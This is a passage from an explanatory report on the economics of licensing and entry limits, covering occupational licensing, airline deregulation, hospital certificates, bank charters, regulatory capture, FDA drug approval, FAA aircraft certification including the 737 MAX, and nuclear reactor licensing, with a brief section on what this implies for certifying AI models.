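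"A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States" estimates that moving an occupation from fully unlicensed to fully licensed raises hourly wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but reduces employment by 29%. The total value that workers and customers get from the occupation falls by about 12%. Workers bear about 70% of this loss, because higher wages make up for only about 60% of the cost of the extra training. Customers bear the rest, because the amount they are willing to pay for the service rises by only about 80% as much as its price.

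The estimated loss to customers is 3.5%, with a standard error of 3.8 points, so the data fit anything from a loss of about 11% to a gain of about 4%. The loss to workers is statistically clearer, but it depends on the fall in employment, which shrinks to about 8% and loses statistical significance when Kleiner and Soltas compare only similar occupations within a state. The total also depends on two figures taken from other research, and it ranges from about 8% to 22% under the alternatives they tried.

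Kleiner and Soltas measure the benefit to customers by what customers will pay. This works even if buyers cannot judge individual practitioners, as long as they know roughly how good an occupation is on average. The method would miss a benefit that buyers underrate, such as safer wiring, and it assumes no harm to third parties. The main results also do not cover physicians or lawyers, whom every state licenses. When Kleiner and Soltas extrapolate to such occupations, they find that a licence raises what customers will pay by about 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. They find no increase on average for occupations that no state licenses. These estimates lie outside the range of the data and deserve less confidence than the main results, but they suggest that legislatures have not chosen which occupations to license entirely at random.

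In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied how customers choose professionals on a large online platform, where people request home improvements and professionals offer to do the work. The data covered more than a million requests posted in 2015, across hundreds of kinds of job, according to the trade publication JLC. The platform verified licences and displayed them on professionals' profiles. When a licence appeared varied for reasons that the researchers treat as unrelated to the professional's quality, so they could test whether displaying it won more work.

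Whether a provider was licensed made little difference to customers, who responded much more to reviews and prices. A separate survey of consumers gave the same result. An earlier version of *Consumer Protection in an Online World* also compared states and found that stricter licensing rules went with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers.

This is good evidence that reviews can give customers much of the protection a licence would against problems they can easily notice, such as a badly painted wall or a late plumber. It is weaker evidence about hidden faults. A customer who gives five stars on the day the electrician leaves cannot know whether the wiring will cause a fire in ten years. Some customers may also have ignored the licence because they assumed everyone on the platform had one.

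The best evidence for licensing comes from physicians and midwives in the early twentieth century. A few studies link licensing in that period to lower death rates, according to a commentary at Econlib. The best known is Anderson and co-authors' 2020 study of early midwifery laws. According to the same commentary, studies of licensing in this century often find little benefit to consumers, and a recent book of American and European case studies concludes that licensing is not improving the quality of services.

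The early and modern results probably differ because the laws addressed different problems. A woman choosing a midwife in 1910 might have had only a few births to learn from, and a mistake could kill her or the child. She had no online reviews, and before the laws anyone could call herself a midwife, so even a low standard could exclude dangerous practitioners. Midwifery met both of Arrow's conditions, that the choice is difficult and that a mistake can do terrible harm, while hiring a painter today meets neither. Modern studies also compare states where the worst work may already be rare, so they often measure the effect of requiring more training in a trade that is already adequate. In the example, the early laws resemble the move from no standard to 34, and many modern ones resemble the move from 34 to 60.

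### What carries over to AI

A business that buys access to an AI model is usually in a better position than Arrow's patient, because it can run as many trials as it likes. A company that wants a model to process invoices, for example, can test it on 1,000 invoices its staff have already checked. If the model gets 2% wrong, the company will see about 20 mistakes and can decide whether the model is worth the price. It can also compare rival models on the same invoices, or ask for a guarantee, which was one of Akerlof's remedies. It will have to repeat the test when the developer changes the model, but that is a modest expense. Concern about ordinary reliability of this kind therefore gives little reason to require a licence.

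Rare failures are much harder to test for. Suppose that once in a million tasks the model sends a customer's bank details to a stranger. A test of 1,000 invoices would have a 99.9% chance of missing this. The company would need about three million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Yet if the company processes 100,000 invoices a day, the failure will happen about every ten days. These figures assume that failures occur at random. An attacker looking for an input that triggers the failure may find it much sooner, even if an honest tester might never think to try it.

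An independent laboratory could run the three million trials once and publish the result for every buyer, which would be cheaper than each company repeating them. This is a good argument for certification, perhaps with public money, since buyers could share the results without paying the laboratory, which is Friedman's problem. A certificate would help the company choose a model, but it would do less for the customer whose bank details leaked, who had no part in that choice and may not know that the company uses AI.

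## Why have governments limited the number of firms in a market?

Governments have often capped the number of firms in a market because they thought it already had enough. Some of these caps lasted for decades and then ended, so economists can compare the same industry with and without a cap.

### When one firm is cheapest

Building a water network costs a lot, but pumping one more unit of water through it costs little. Suppose a network costs $100m, each unit of water then costs $1, and a town buys 10m units. One firm spends $110m, or $11 a unit. If a second firm builds its own network and takes half the customers, each firm spends $105m on 5m units, or $21 a unit. The town gets the same amount of water, but supplying it costs $100m more because there are two networks. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly, because one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than two.

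This explains why the town should have one supplier, but it is less clear why the law should forbid a second. If the first firm charges $11, a rival that matched the price and won half the customers would lose $10 on every unit, so it would stay out even without a ban. A rival might enter if the first firm charged $25, but banning it would not help the town, because the first firm could keep charging $25. Governments therefore usually combine a protected monopoly with a limit on its prices, and once the price is held at $11, the ban on entry makes little difference.

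In 1968, the economist Harold Demsetz suggested that the town could instead auction the right to be its only supplier, awarding it to the firm that offered to charge customers the lowest price. Firms would then compete before anyone laid a pipe. This works less well when the contract runs for decades, because costs change and the winner can demand better terms once the town depends on it.

Growth also weakens the case for a monopoly. If the town buys 100m units, one firm costs $2 a unit and two cost $3. At 1,000m units the figures are $1.10 and $1.20, and competition would have to make the firms only slightly more efficient to be worth the second network. A legal monopoly does not end by itself when the market outgrows it. (Frontier AI has a similar cost pattern, with expensive training and much cheaper use, though several firms compete in it.)

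### The duty to serve everyone

Governments often require a protected firm to serve everybody at a similar price, including customers who cost more to serve than they pay. For example, a postal service might deliver 8m city letters at a cost of $1 each and 2m rural letters at $6 each. If it charges $2 for every letter, it takes in $20m and spends $20m. A rival that delivers only in the cities can charge $1.50 and take all 8m city letters. The postal service then loses $8m on its rural letters and must either triple the rural price or stop delivering them. Taking only the profitable customers is known as cream-skimming, and preventing it is a reason to ban entry even when the government already controls prices.

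The rival has not wasted anything, however. City customers had been paying $8m more than their letters cost to deliver, and rural customers $8m less. The ban preserved what was in effect a tax on city customers to subsidize rural ones. A government that wants cheap rural post could pay the $8m itself and let anyone deliver in the cities. But it would have to raise the money through ordinary taxes, which have drawbacks too, and legislators may prefer a subsidy they never have to vote for.

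### Forty years of airline certificates

The American airline industry was a test of these arguments and of another, that competition could be "ruinous". Once an airline has bought its planes and scheduled a flight, carrying one more passenger costs it very little. If too many airlines fly a route, each may cut fares towards that small cost to fill its seats, and none then earns enough to replace its planes. People who feared this expected bankruptcies, poor maintenance and abandoned routes.

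Congress put the airlines under federal economic control in 1938 because it was concerned about safety, the airlines' finances and what it saw as unequal treatment of airlines and other kinds of transport, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Airline Deregulation* (2006). The Civil Aeronautics Board soon took charge, and no airline could fly between states without its certificate. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Civil Aeronautics Board*, the board had to find that the applicant was "fit, willing and able" to fly and that the public convenience and necessity required the service. The second test was a judgement about the market, so the board could reject an excellent airline because others already flew the route.

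The board therefore had to decide how many airlines each route could support. For one group of routes, it combined 45 applications from 25 airlines into a single proceeding (*CAB v. State Airlines, Inc*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1950). It admitted a third airline to the Chicago–Miami market because it found the market large enough to "support three carriers" (*E. Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd*, Second Circuit, 1959). Airlines that already held certificates fought to keep others out. They and several railroads went to court over the board's treatment of non-scheduled airlines (*Am. Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd*, D.C. Circuit, 1956).

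The United States had 16 trunk airlines, the carriers on the main interstate routes, in 1938. By 1974 it had 10, although new airlines had applied 79 times to start service. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation.

The CAB also set fares, using a formula that covered an airline's costs and added a fixed rate of return. Airlines therefore had little reason to cut costs and could pass higher wages on to passengers. Since they could not undercut each other, they competed mostly on the quality of service.

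The board had no power over flights within a single state, so economists could compare airlines it controlled with airlines it didn't. Airlines that flew only inside California charged about half as much as certificated airlines while offering frequent flights with fuller planes. In 1962, the economist Richard Caves found no economies of scale across whole airlines, so airlines did not look like a natural monopoly. Congress phased out the controls on routes and fares through the *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978*.

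### Fares and service after 1978

GAO used a sample of one in ten tickets to compare fares in 1980 and 2005. It found that, in 2005 dollars, most passengers paid less, but fares fell much faster on long trips than on short ones.

| | 1980 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Median round-trip fare | $414 | $256 |
| Median fare, trips over 1,500 miles | $680 | $326 |
| Median fare, trips of 250 miles or less | $230 | $201 |
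| Average fare, smallest markets | $412 | $348 |
| Average number of competing airlines per route | 2.2 | 3.5 |

Deregulation does not account for the whole fall in fares. Fares per mile had been dropping since the early 1960s, when jets came into service, and the trend did not change sharply in 1978. Economists have tried to separate the effects by estimating what fares the board's formula would have produced in later years. In work that GAO reviews, Rose and Borenstein estimated that fares in 2004 were about 30% below that level, a saving of $5bn for the year. Winston and Morrison allowed for productivity gains and fuller planes, and estimated a 22% reduction. A former board official objected that the board permitted discounts that the later formula omits, so such estimates may be too high. The Californian comparison avoids this problem because it uses fares charged in the same years, though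 a few busy routes in one state are not typical of the country.

Deregulation left some passengers worse off. People on short routes, which the board's fares had subsidised, probably pay more than they would have under regulation. GAO's earlier *Airline Deregulation* (1996) found that the average fare per passenger mile had fallen by 9% at the airports of small communities and by 8% at those of large ones. But it also found that fares had risen in parts of the Southeast and Appalachia. In testimony the same month, GAO (1996) added that one or two airlines dominated many of the airports with higher fares and that some smaller communities had lost flights.

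Congress had expected this and chose to pay for some rural service openly. By 2006 the government was subsidising flights to about 150 communities for $109m a year, roughly 2% of Rose and Borenstein's estimated saving. The subsidy guarantees only minimal service, so it does not make up for everything those communities lost. Still, its low cost suggests that protecting every airline from competition was a very expensive way to keep small towns connected.

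The people who feared ruinous competition were right about the airlines' finances. Airlines filed for bankruptcy 162 times between 1978 and 2005, and the industry made operating losses of nearly $28bn from 2001. When United and US Airways ended their pension plans, workers and pensioners lost more than $5bn in promised benefits, and the federal pension insurer took on costs of nearly $10bn. But passenger boardings rose from 254 million in 1978 to 670 million in 2005, and GAO found no evidence that bankrupt airlines had harmed healthy ones. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, discuss volatile profits and the power of dominant airlines at length, and still find "little reason to second-guess airline deregulation".

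Congress kept the safety rules when it deregulated the airlines in 1978. The Federal Aviation Administration still decided who was fit to fly, and air travel became safer afterwards. A government can therefore remove an entry cap and keep a demanding safety licence, so anyone who defends a cap on safety grounds has to explain why the licence would not be enough.

### Certificates for hospitals

American states applied a similar test to hospitals. New York passed the first certificate-of-need law in 1964, and in 1974 Congress pressed the other states to follow. Under these laws, before a hospital can add beds or expensive machines, it must persuade state officials that the area needs them. In many states, existing hospitals may argue at the hearing that the additions aren't needed.

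The economic argument for limiting hospital capacity, unlike the one for airlines, is that extra beds raise spending. Insurers pay most hospital bills and doctors largely decide how much care patients receive, so a new bed tends to be filled whether or not anyone badly needs it. In most markets, extra capacity would lower prices. Researchers could test this argument because Congress stopped requiring states to limit capacity in 1986 and some states repealed their laws.

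Conover and Sloan (1998) found that long-standing certificate-of-need laws were associated with about 5% less spending per person on acute care, but with no significant reduction in total health spending. Spending did not surge in states that repealed their laws. The laws may have moved some care out of hospitals without making it cheaper overall.

A better argument is that limiting the number of hospitals can improve quality. Surgical teams that operate often tend to get better results, so concentrating heart surgery in a few hospitals could save lives. Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues (2002) found that the odds of death after bypass surgery were 22% higher for older patients in states without certificate laws. But DiSesa and colleagues (2006), using the surgeons' national database, found no such difference. States with and without these laws also differ in other ways that neither study could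 fully account for. Even if the benefit is real, a state could get it by withdrawing permission from any heart unit that performs too few operations, without deciding how many hospitals it needs.

### Why a protected bank may be more careful

Limits on entry could also make firms safer by making them more profitable. A licence to run a bank, called a charter, is worth more when few others hold one, and the owners lose it if the bank fails.

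Suppose shareholders have $5m in a bank whose deposits the government insures. The bank can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $12m or losing $20m, which loses $4m on average. But the shareholders can lose only their $5m, because the insurer pays the other $15m, so they gain $3.5m on average. If failure would also cost them a charter worth $10m in future profits, they would lose $1.5m on average and refuse the gamble. If new competitors cut the charter's value to $2m, the shareholders would gain $2.5m on average and take the gamble.

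Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American deposit insurance seemed to work well for most of fifty years, then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. The premium a bank paid did not depend on its risks, so banks had always been tempted to gamble. Keeley argued that rising competition had reduced the value of charters, and that banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital. In a working paper of the same title, he tested this on 85 large banks from 1970 to 1986 and found that risk rose as charter values fell.

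In several later studies, banks with valuable charters took fewer risks, but the evidence on competition itself is mixed. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found that loan losses fell after American states let banks open branches more freely, partly because better-run banks took business from worse ones. Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) used a theoretical model to show how market power could make a bank less safe. In the model, a bank with few rivals charges more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest take bigger risks and default more often. Protection from competition can therefore make a bank's owners more careful while also leading its borrowers to take more risks.

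A regulator can also give owners something to lose without restricting entry. In the example, if the charter is worth only $2m, requiring the shareholders to put in $11m of their own money instead of $5m would make them refuse the gamble. Banks resist such requirements partly because their shareholders bear the cost. The cost of an entry cap falls on depositors and borrowers, who are less likely to notice it.

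### Scarce frequencies, foreign owners and unfit ones

Governments have a physical reason to limit the number of radio stations. Two stations broadcasting on the same frequency in the same area will drown each other out, so someone must have the exclusive right to use that frequency there. American officials long took this to mean that they should choose the broadcasters, and they held hearings to compare applicants' merits.

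Ronald Coase argued in a 1959 article on the Federal Communications Commission that land and labour are scarce, as radio frequencies are, yet nobody holds hearings to decide who deserves them. He proposed that the government define rights to use frequencies and sell them to the highest bidder, who could later resell them. Congress authorised such auctions in 1993. Coase's argument shows that scarcity justifies exclusive rights but gives officials no reason to judge who should have them. Officials may have other reasons, such as wanting local stations in small towns. An auction would not produce those stations unless the government attached conditions to the sale.

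National security is a common reason for excluding foreign owners. The 1978 Act let American airlines choose their routes and fares, but did not open domestic routes to foreign airlines. The transport economist Kenneth Button notes that airlines still had to be "American citizens", and traces the thinking back to the Jones Act of 1920, which protects American shipping. A government may reasonably want ships and planes that it can call on in a war. But the rule also shields domestic firms from competition, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger.

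Stigler suggested testing such claims by asking whether a government that cared about the stated goal would have chosen the policy. The United States once defended its quotas on imported oil as a way to maintain domestic production in case of war. A tariff would have done the same and raised money for the Treasury, whereas the quotas gave that money to the oil companies that received them.

Governments also license some trades to keep out particular people. Casino regulators look for links to organised crime, and bank regulators ask whether an owner might lend depositors' money to himself. These checks can be slow and intrusive, but they don't require regulators to judge how many firms the market needs.

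### Capture

Stigler doubted that governments limited entry mainly to help the public. He thought that regulation is usually acquired by the industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Stigler's article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Stigler's explanation depends on who finds it worthwhile to take part in politics. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 each and gives ten firms $8m each. The country loses $20m overall, but no consumer will spend an evening studying the rule to save a dollar, while each firm would willingly pay for lobbyists. The firms can also supply the votes and money that politicians need. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took the idea that small groups organise more easily from the economist Mancur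 Olson.

Stigler also explained why industries ask for limits on entry when they could ask for cash. A subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, while a limit on entry keeps the gains with existing firms. He predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek such a limit. His examples besides the airlines included banking, where federal officials had used their power over deposit insurance to cut the rate of new bank openings by 60%. In trucking, the number of licensed interstate firms fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even as the freight they carried grew enormously. Natural monopoly could not explain this decline, because trucking has no large fixed cost like that of a water network.

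His most careful test used the limits that states placed on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads wanted to hold back their new competitors. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where trains ran longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half the variation among states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

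The road-quality result would also be expected if officials were trying to protect roads, so the truck study does not show that private interests explain everything. Stigler's test of occupational licensing gave even weaker evidence. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was large and concentrated in cities, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust". An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

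Sam Peltzman gave the theory a more moderate form in 1976. He assumed that a politician chooses the price p to maximise political support, S(p, π), which falls as the price rises and grows with the industry's profit, π. The best price for the politician satisfies

∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂π)(dπ/dp) = 0.

A small cut from the monopoly price barely reduces the industry's profit, so a politician can please consumers at almost no cost to the industry. For similar reasons, a politician who gains support from the industry will not cut the price all the way to the competitive level. The industry earns more than it would under competition but less than it would at the monopoly price, and some consumers share in the gains. This fits the Civil Aeronautics Board, which protected airlines but also made them subsidise short routes.

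Neither version easily explains why Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 over the objections of most of the companies the board had protected. Organised firms have an advantage in politics, but they can lose, particularly when voters can see what the protection costs them, as they could from the cheap flights in California.

Capture can also happen through a useful law. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's later view that a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms, because they can better afford to comply. His examples are the evidence the FDA requires for new drugs and the banking rules of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market. Large firms can benefit from such rules without having lobbied for them.

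### Entry rules in 85 countries

Single industries may be unusual, so some economists have looked for the same pattern across whole countries. In *The Regulation of Entry*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002) counted the official procedures needed to start an ordinary small company in 85 countries in 1999. Canada required two procedures, which took two days, while Mozambique required 19, which took at least 149 business days even if no official caused a delay. The average was about ten procedures and 47 days, with fees and other official costs equal to 47% of a year's income per person.

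"The Regulation of Entry" compares three explanations for why governments require new firms to complete official procedures before they can operate. If governments screen new firms to protect the public, countries with more procedures should have better products and less pollution. If established firms have captured the government, countries with more procedures should have less competition and higher profits. If officials create procedures to collect bribes for letting firms through, which the paper calls the tollbooth view, countries with more procedures should be more corrupt.

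Countries that required more procedures had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, even after adjusting for income. They did not have better products, cleaner water or fewer deaths from accidental poisoning. More democratic governments required fewer procedures. The evidence was weaker for the capture theory than for the tollbooth theory. Competition seemed less intense in heavily regulated countries, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for income, and publicly traded firms there were no more profitable.

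Comparing countries cannot show what would happen if one of them changed its rules. A country with dangerous products, weak courts and a timid press might sensibly require more procedures and still end up with worse results than a country that never had these problems. Djankov and his co-authors tried to allow for press freedom and the quality of courts, and still found that more procedures did not go with better outcomes, but they accept that they cannot rule out other such differences. The correlation also does not show that abolishing procedures would reduce corruption, since corrupt officials might find something else to charge for.

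Many governments acted on the findings anyway. Djankov's later survey counted 193 reforms of entry rules in 116 countries between 2003 and 2008. For licensing, the most important limit of the findings is that the researchers deliberately left out industry-specific requirements, including environmental ones, so that they could compare the same simple firm across countries. Their results are a good reason to distrust general paperwork for opening a business, but the researchers did not measure the effect of licensing a bank or a nuclear reactor.

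## How do licences for drugs, aircraft, reactors and banks work, and where have they failed?

Getting permission to sell a drug, fly an airliner, run a reactor or accept deposits can take from a few months to more than ten years, because a regulator has to examine evidence about that particular product or firm. The American systems for these four industries have long records, which include clear successes and some expensive failures.

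### Drugs: more patients as the evidence grows

A company with a promising compound first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the results to the FDA, with details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first human trial. The agency has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the trial can start once an ethics board has approved it. The FDA can halt a trial later if patients appear to be in danger.

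Human trials usually have three phases. In Phase 1, which takes several months, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a dose they can tolerate. In Phase 2, which takes up to two years, they test it in up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works. In Phase 3, which takes one to four years, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. Fewer than one in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market.

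The company then files the marketing application. The FDA's physicians, chemists and statisticians check the company's data, often by rerunning the analysis, and inspectors visit factories and trial sites. The law gives the agency 180 days, but it aims to decide most applications about ten months after accepting them for review, or six months if the drug would be a major advance.

Even a trial of 3,000 patients can easily miss a rare harm. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, the trial has only about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Companies must therefore keep reporting side effects after approval, and must report serious and unexpected ones within 15 days. The FDA can demand new warnings or further studies, and can withdraw its approval. Merck itself withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart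 attacks and strokes.

### Thalidomide and the drugs that never arrived

Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine, led Congress to require evidence of safety in 1938. A Tennessee company had made it by dissolving an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, and had not tested the mixture on animals. Officials could seize the medicine only because its label was false, since "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it did not.

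The 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to object to a new drug, after which the company could sell it. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug caused severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States.

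Kelsey was mainly concerned about nerve damage in patients and had not known about the birth defects. She kept the drug off the market because the company had to show that it was safe and could not. This burden of proof protected people from a danger that nobody at the agency had identified. The law gave people less protection before a drug went on sale. Richardson-Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials, and some of the American cases came from those tablets. In 1962 Congress put human trials under the FDA's control, replaced the 60-day rule with a requirement that the FDA explicitly approve each drug, and made companies prove that their drugs worked.

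Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 amendments cost patients more than they saved. He estimated from the pattern of earlier years that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without the amendments. They actually introduced about 16. He found little sign that the missing drugs would mostly have been ineffective, and he estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

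Peltzman attributed the whole gap between the prediction and the outcome to the law. But the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it also fell in countries without the American law, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. The law therefore probably did less harm than Peltzman thought, though it is unlikely to have done none, since the amendments made each new drug slower and more expensive to develop.

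### Two kinds of error

A regulator can mistakenly approve a harmful or useless product, or mistakenly refuse a useful one. Delaying a useful product has the same effect as refusing it until the approval comes. With the same amount of evidence, a stricter standard prevents some bad approvals only by causing more refusals of useful products.

Suppose companies test 2,000 drugs, half of which work. At the usual threshold, the regulator accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug, and each trial is large enough that 80% of the useful drugs pass. The table shows what happens if the regulator changes the threshold but not the size of the trials.

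| Chance of approving a useless drug | Useless drugs approved | Useful drugs refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 25 | 200 |
| 8% | 80 | About 80 |
| 20% | 200 | 25 |

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the share of candidate drugs that are useless, α the chance of approving a useless one and β the chance of refusing a useful one. If a wrong approval costs A and a wrong refusal costs R, the expected cost per drug is

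pαA + (1 − p)βR.

If the two errors are equally harmful, the 8% threshold is the best of the three. For a disease that kills quickly and has no other treatment, a wrong refusal might be five times as harmful as a wrong approval, and then 20% is best. The 2.5% threshold is best if a wrong approval is about five times as harmful as a wrong refusal. A larger trial would make both errors less likely, but patients would wait longer for the result.

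Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, did this calculation for real diseases, using American data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from wrong decisions. In an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo put the best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and which they treated as having no existing therapy, at 27.9%. The usual 2.5% was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

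The calculation is a strong argument against using one threshold for everything, but its exact figures are less reliable, because a lower standard might encourage companies to test weaker drugs. In the example, if four candidates in five were useless instead of one in two, the best threshold for the fatal disease would fall from about 20% to about 9%. A regulator therefore needs to estimate beforehand how likely a drug is to work. The FDA has issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which formally combine earlier knowledge with trial results. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the agency's decision to describe that knowledge as pre-study information rather than subjective belief.

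Officials also have personal reasons to fear approving a harmful drug more than delaying a useful one. People injured by an approved drug can testify before Congress, and journalists can ask who approved it. A patient who dies while a useful drug awaits approval usually never learns that it might have helped. AIDS patients in the late 1980s were an exception. They knew which drugs were in trials, and they protested outside the FDA. In 1992 the agency adopted a faster route for serious diseases, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, but requires it to confirm the benefit later.

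### Aircraft: the design, the factory, the plane and the airline

A new airliner needs three certificates before it can carry passengers, and the airline needs one of its own. These certificates count as licences here because flying without them is unlawful.

| Certificate | What the applicant must show | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The design meets the safety rules | Usually valid indefinitely, but the FAA can suspend or revoke it |
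| Production | The factory can reliably reproduce the design | The FAA audits the factory and its quality controls |
| Airworthiness | This particular plane matches the approved design and is safe | The FAA can order repairs to planes in service |
| Air carrier | The airline can operate safely | The FAA reviews the airline periodically |

The type certificate takes longest. The FAA estimates five to nine years for a new type of aircraft and three to five for a major change to an existing one. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the agency and the manufacturer first settle which rules apply to the design. The manufacturer then proposes a test, analysis or inspection to show compliance with each rule, and the FAA decides whether that method is sound. Prototype inspections and flight tests follow, so both sides know what counts as passing before anyone sees the results.

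When no existing rule suits a new feature on an aircraft, the FAA can write "special conditions" for that aircraft. The agency has relied on these more as flight decks have become more automated (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*).

An airline goes through a separate five-phase process, set out in the FAA's *Introduction to Certification*. Officials check the airline's procedures on paper, then watch it operate an aircraft in proving tests before it can carry paying passengers. The process commonly takes a year or more. Airlines and repair stations must report serious defects in aircraft they operate or service, and the FAA looks for patterns across these reports. It can then order every operator of an aircraft type to inspect or replace a part.

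American airlines became very safe under this system. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites an FAA figure that deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% over about 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines made more than 10 million flights a year, and one passenger died in total. The collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people, but it was not caused by a fault in the airliner's design. Certification contributed to this record, as did pilot training, air traffic control and independent investigation of accidents.

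### The 737 MAX

The FAA has only about 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to oversee nearly every civil aircraft made in the United States. The law lets it delegate much of the checking to manufacturers' employees, who are supposed to act on the agency's behalf. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA intended to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep the new and dangerous ones.

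Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012, as a change to an existing design. The plane had larger engines, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it was pointing too high. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly even when the nose was not too high. The FAA approved the plane in March 2017. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people on board.

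The FAA had delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing's delegated staff sometimes did not tell the FAA about safety problems because no rule required them to. In an internal Boeing survey, 39% of these employees reported "undue pressure". The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in ways that helped Boeing, and it blamed regulatory capture.

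Democratic staff wrote the committee's account, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the FAA's lack of knowledge. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the inspector general's report, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA says its own experts tested MCAS in flight. That does not contradict the finding, because a pilot can test a plane with working sensors without learning what Boeing assumed would happen if a sensor failed.

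Capture is only part of the explanation, because Congress had also repeatedly told the FAA to delegate more, and a 2018 law directed it to make full use of delegation. According to Elias, Congress repealed that instruction after the crashes and made it unlawful to interfere with delegated staff. Delegation is useful because Boeing's engineers know its planes better than any official can. But it becomes dangerous when the regulator no longer knows enough to tell which questions it should decide itself.

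The FAA had other warnings about Boeing. In 2015 it settled a series of enforcement cases against the company for $12m, with up to $24m more due if Boeing broke the agreement. Boeing had made more than $80bn in gross profits while most of the violations were occurring. By comparison, the crashes grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes in 2019 and for its 787s in 2022.

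In September 2025 the FAA began to return this power to Boeing, and the two issued certificates in alternate weeks. The agency found that production quality was comparable whichever of them signed, and it returned the power in full in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). Alternating the inspectors was a sensible test, but it tested only whether finished planes matched the approved design. The MAX crashed because the approved design was dangerous, so the result does not show how much design work the agency can safely delegate.

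The FAA reviewed the next versions of the plane much more slowly. It approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, after what it called "almost a decade" of review (FAA, 2026). The agency required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts, and a redesigned system for keeping ice off the engines. These changes probably made the plane safer, though nobody has shown how many of the extra years they needed.

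### Reactors: a safe record and few new plants

Under the older route, a company needs two permissions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). To get a construction permit, it submits a preliminary design and evidence that the site is suitable. It then builds the plant and submits the final design when it applies for an operating licence. Staff review safety and environmental effects at each stage, usually over several years, and an independent committee of experts advises the commission.

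This route is financially very risky for the company. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6bn and was essentially complete by the mid-1980s, but state and county officials refused to take part in plans to evacuate the area. The plant closed in 1989 without entering commercial service.

That year the NRC created a combined licence, which settles the design, the site and the conditions of operation before construction. The company still has to show that the finished plant passes inspections and tests agreed in advance. An operating licence normally lasts 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 more. Inspectors work at every plant, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down, or suspend or revoke its licence.

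No accident at an American commercial power reactor is known to have killed a member of the public through radiation. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of a reactor core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all of the radioactive material inside. The failure has been that too few reactors were built. The NRC authorised no new power reactors between 1978 and 2012, and many of the plants that companies abandoned would have replaced coal, which kills people through air pollution every year. The NRC's responsibility for reactor safety did not extend to the deaths that more reactors might have prevented.

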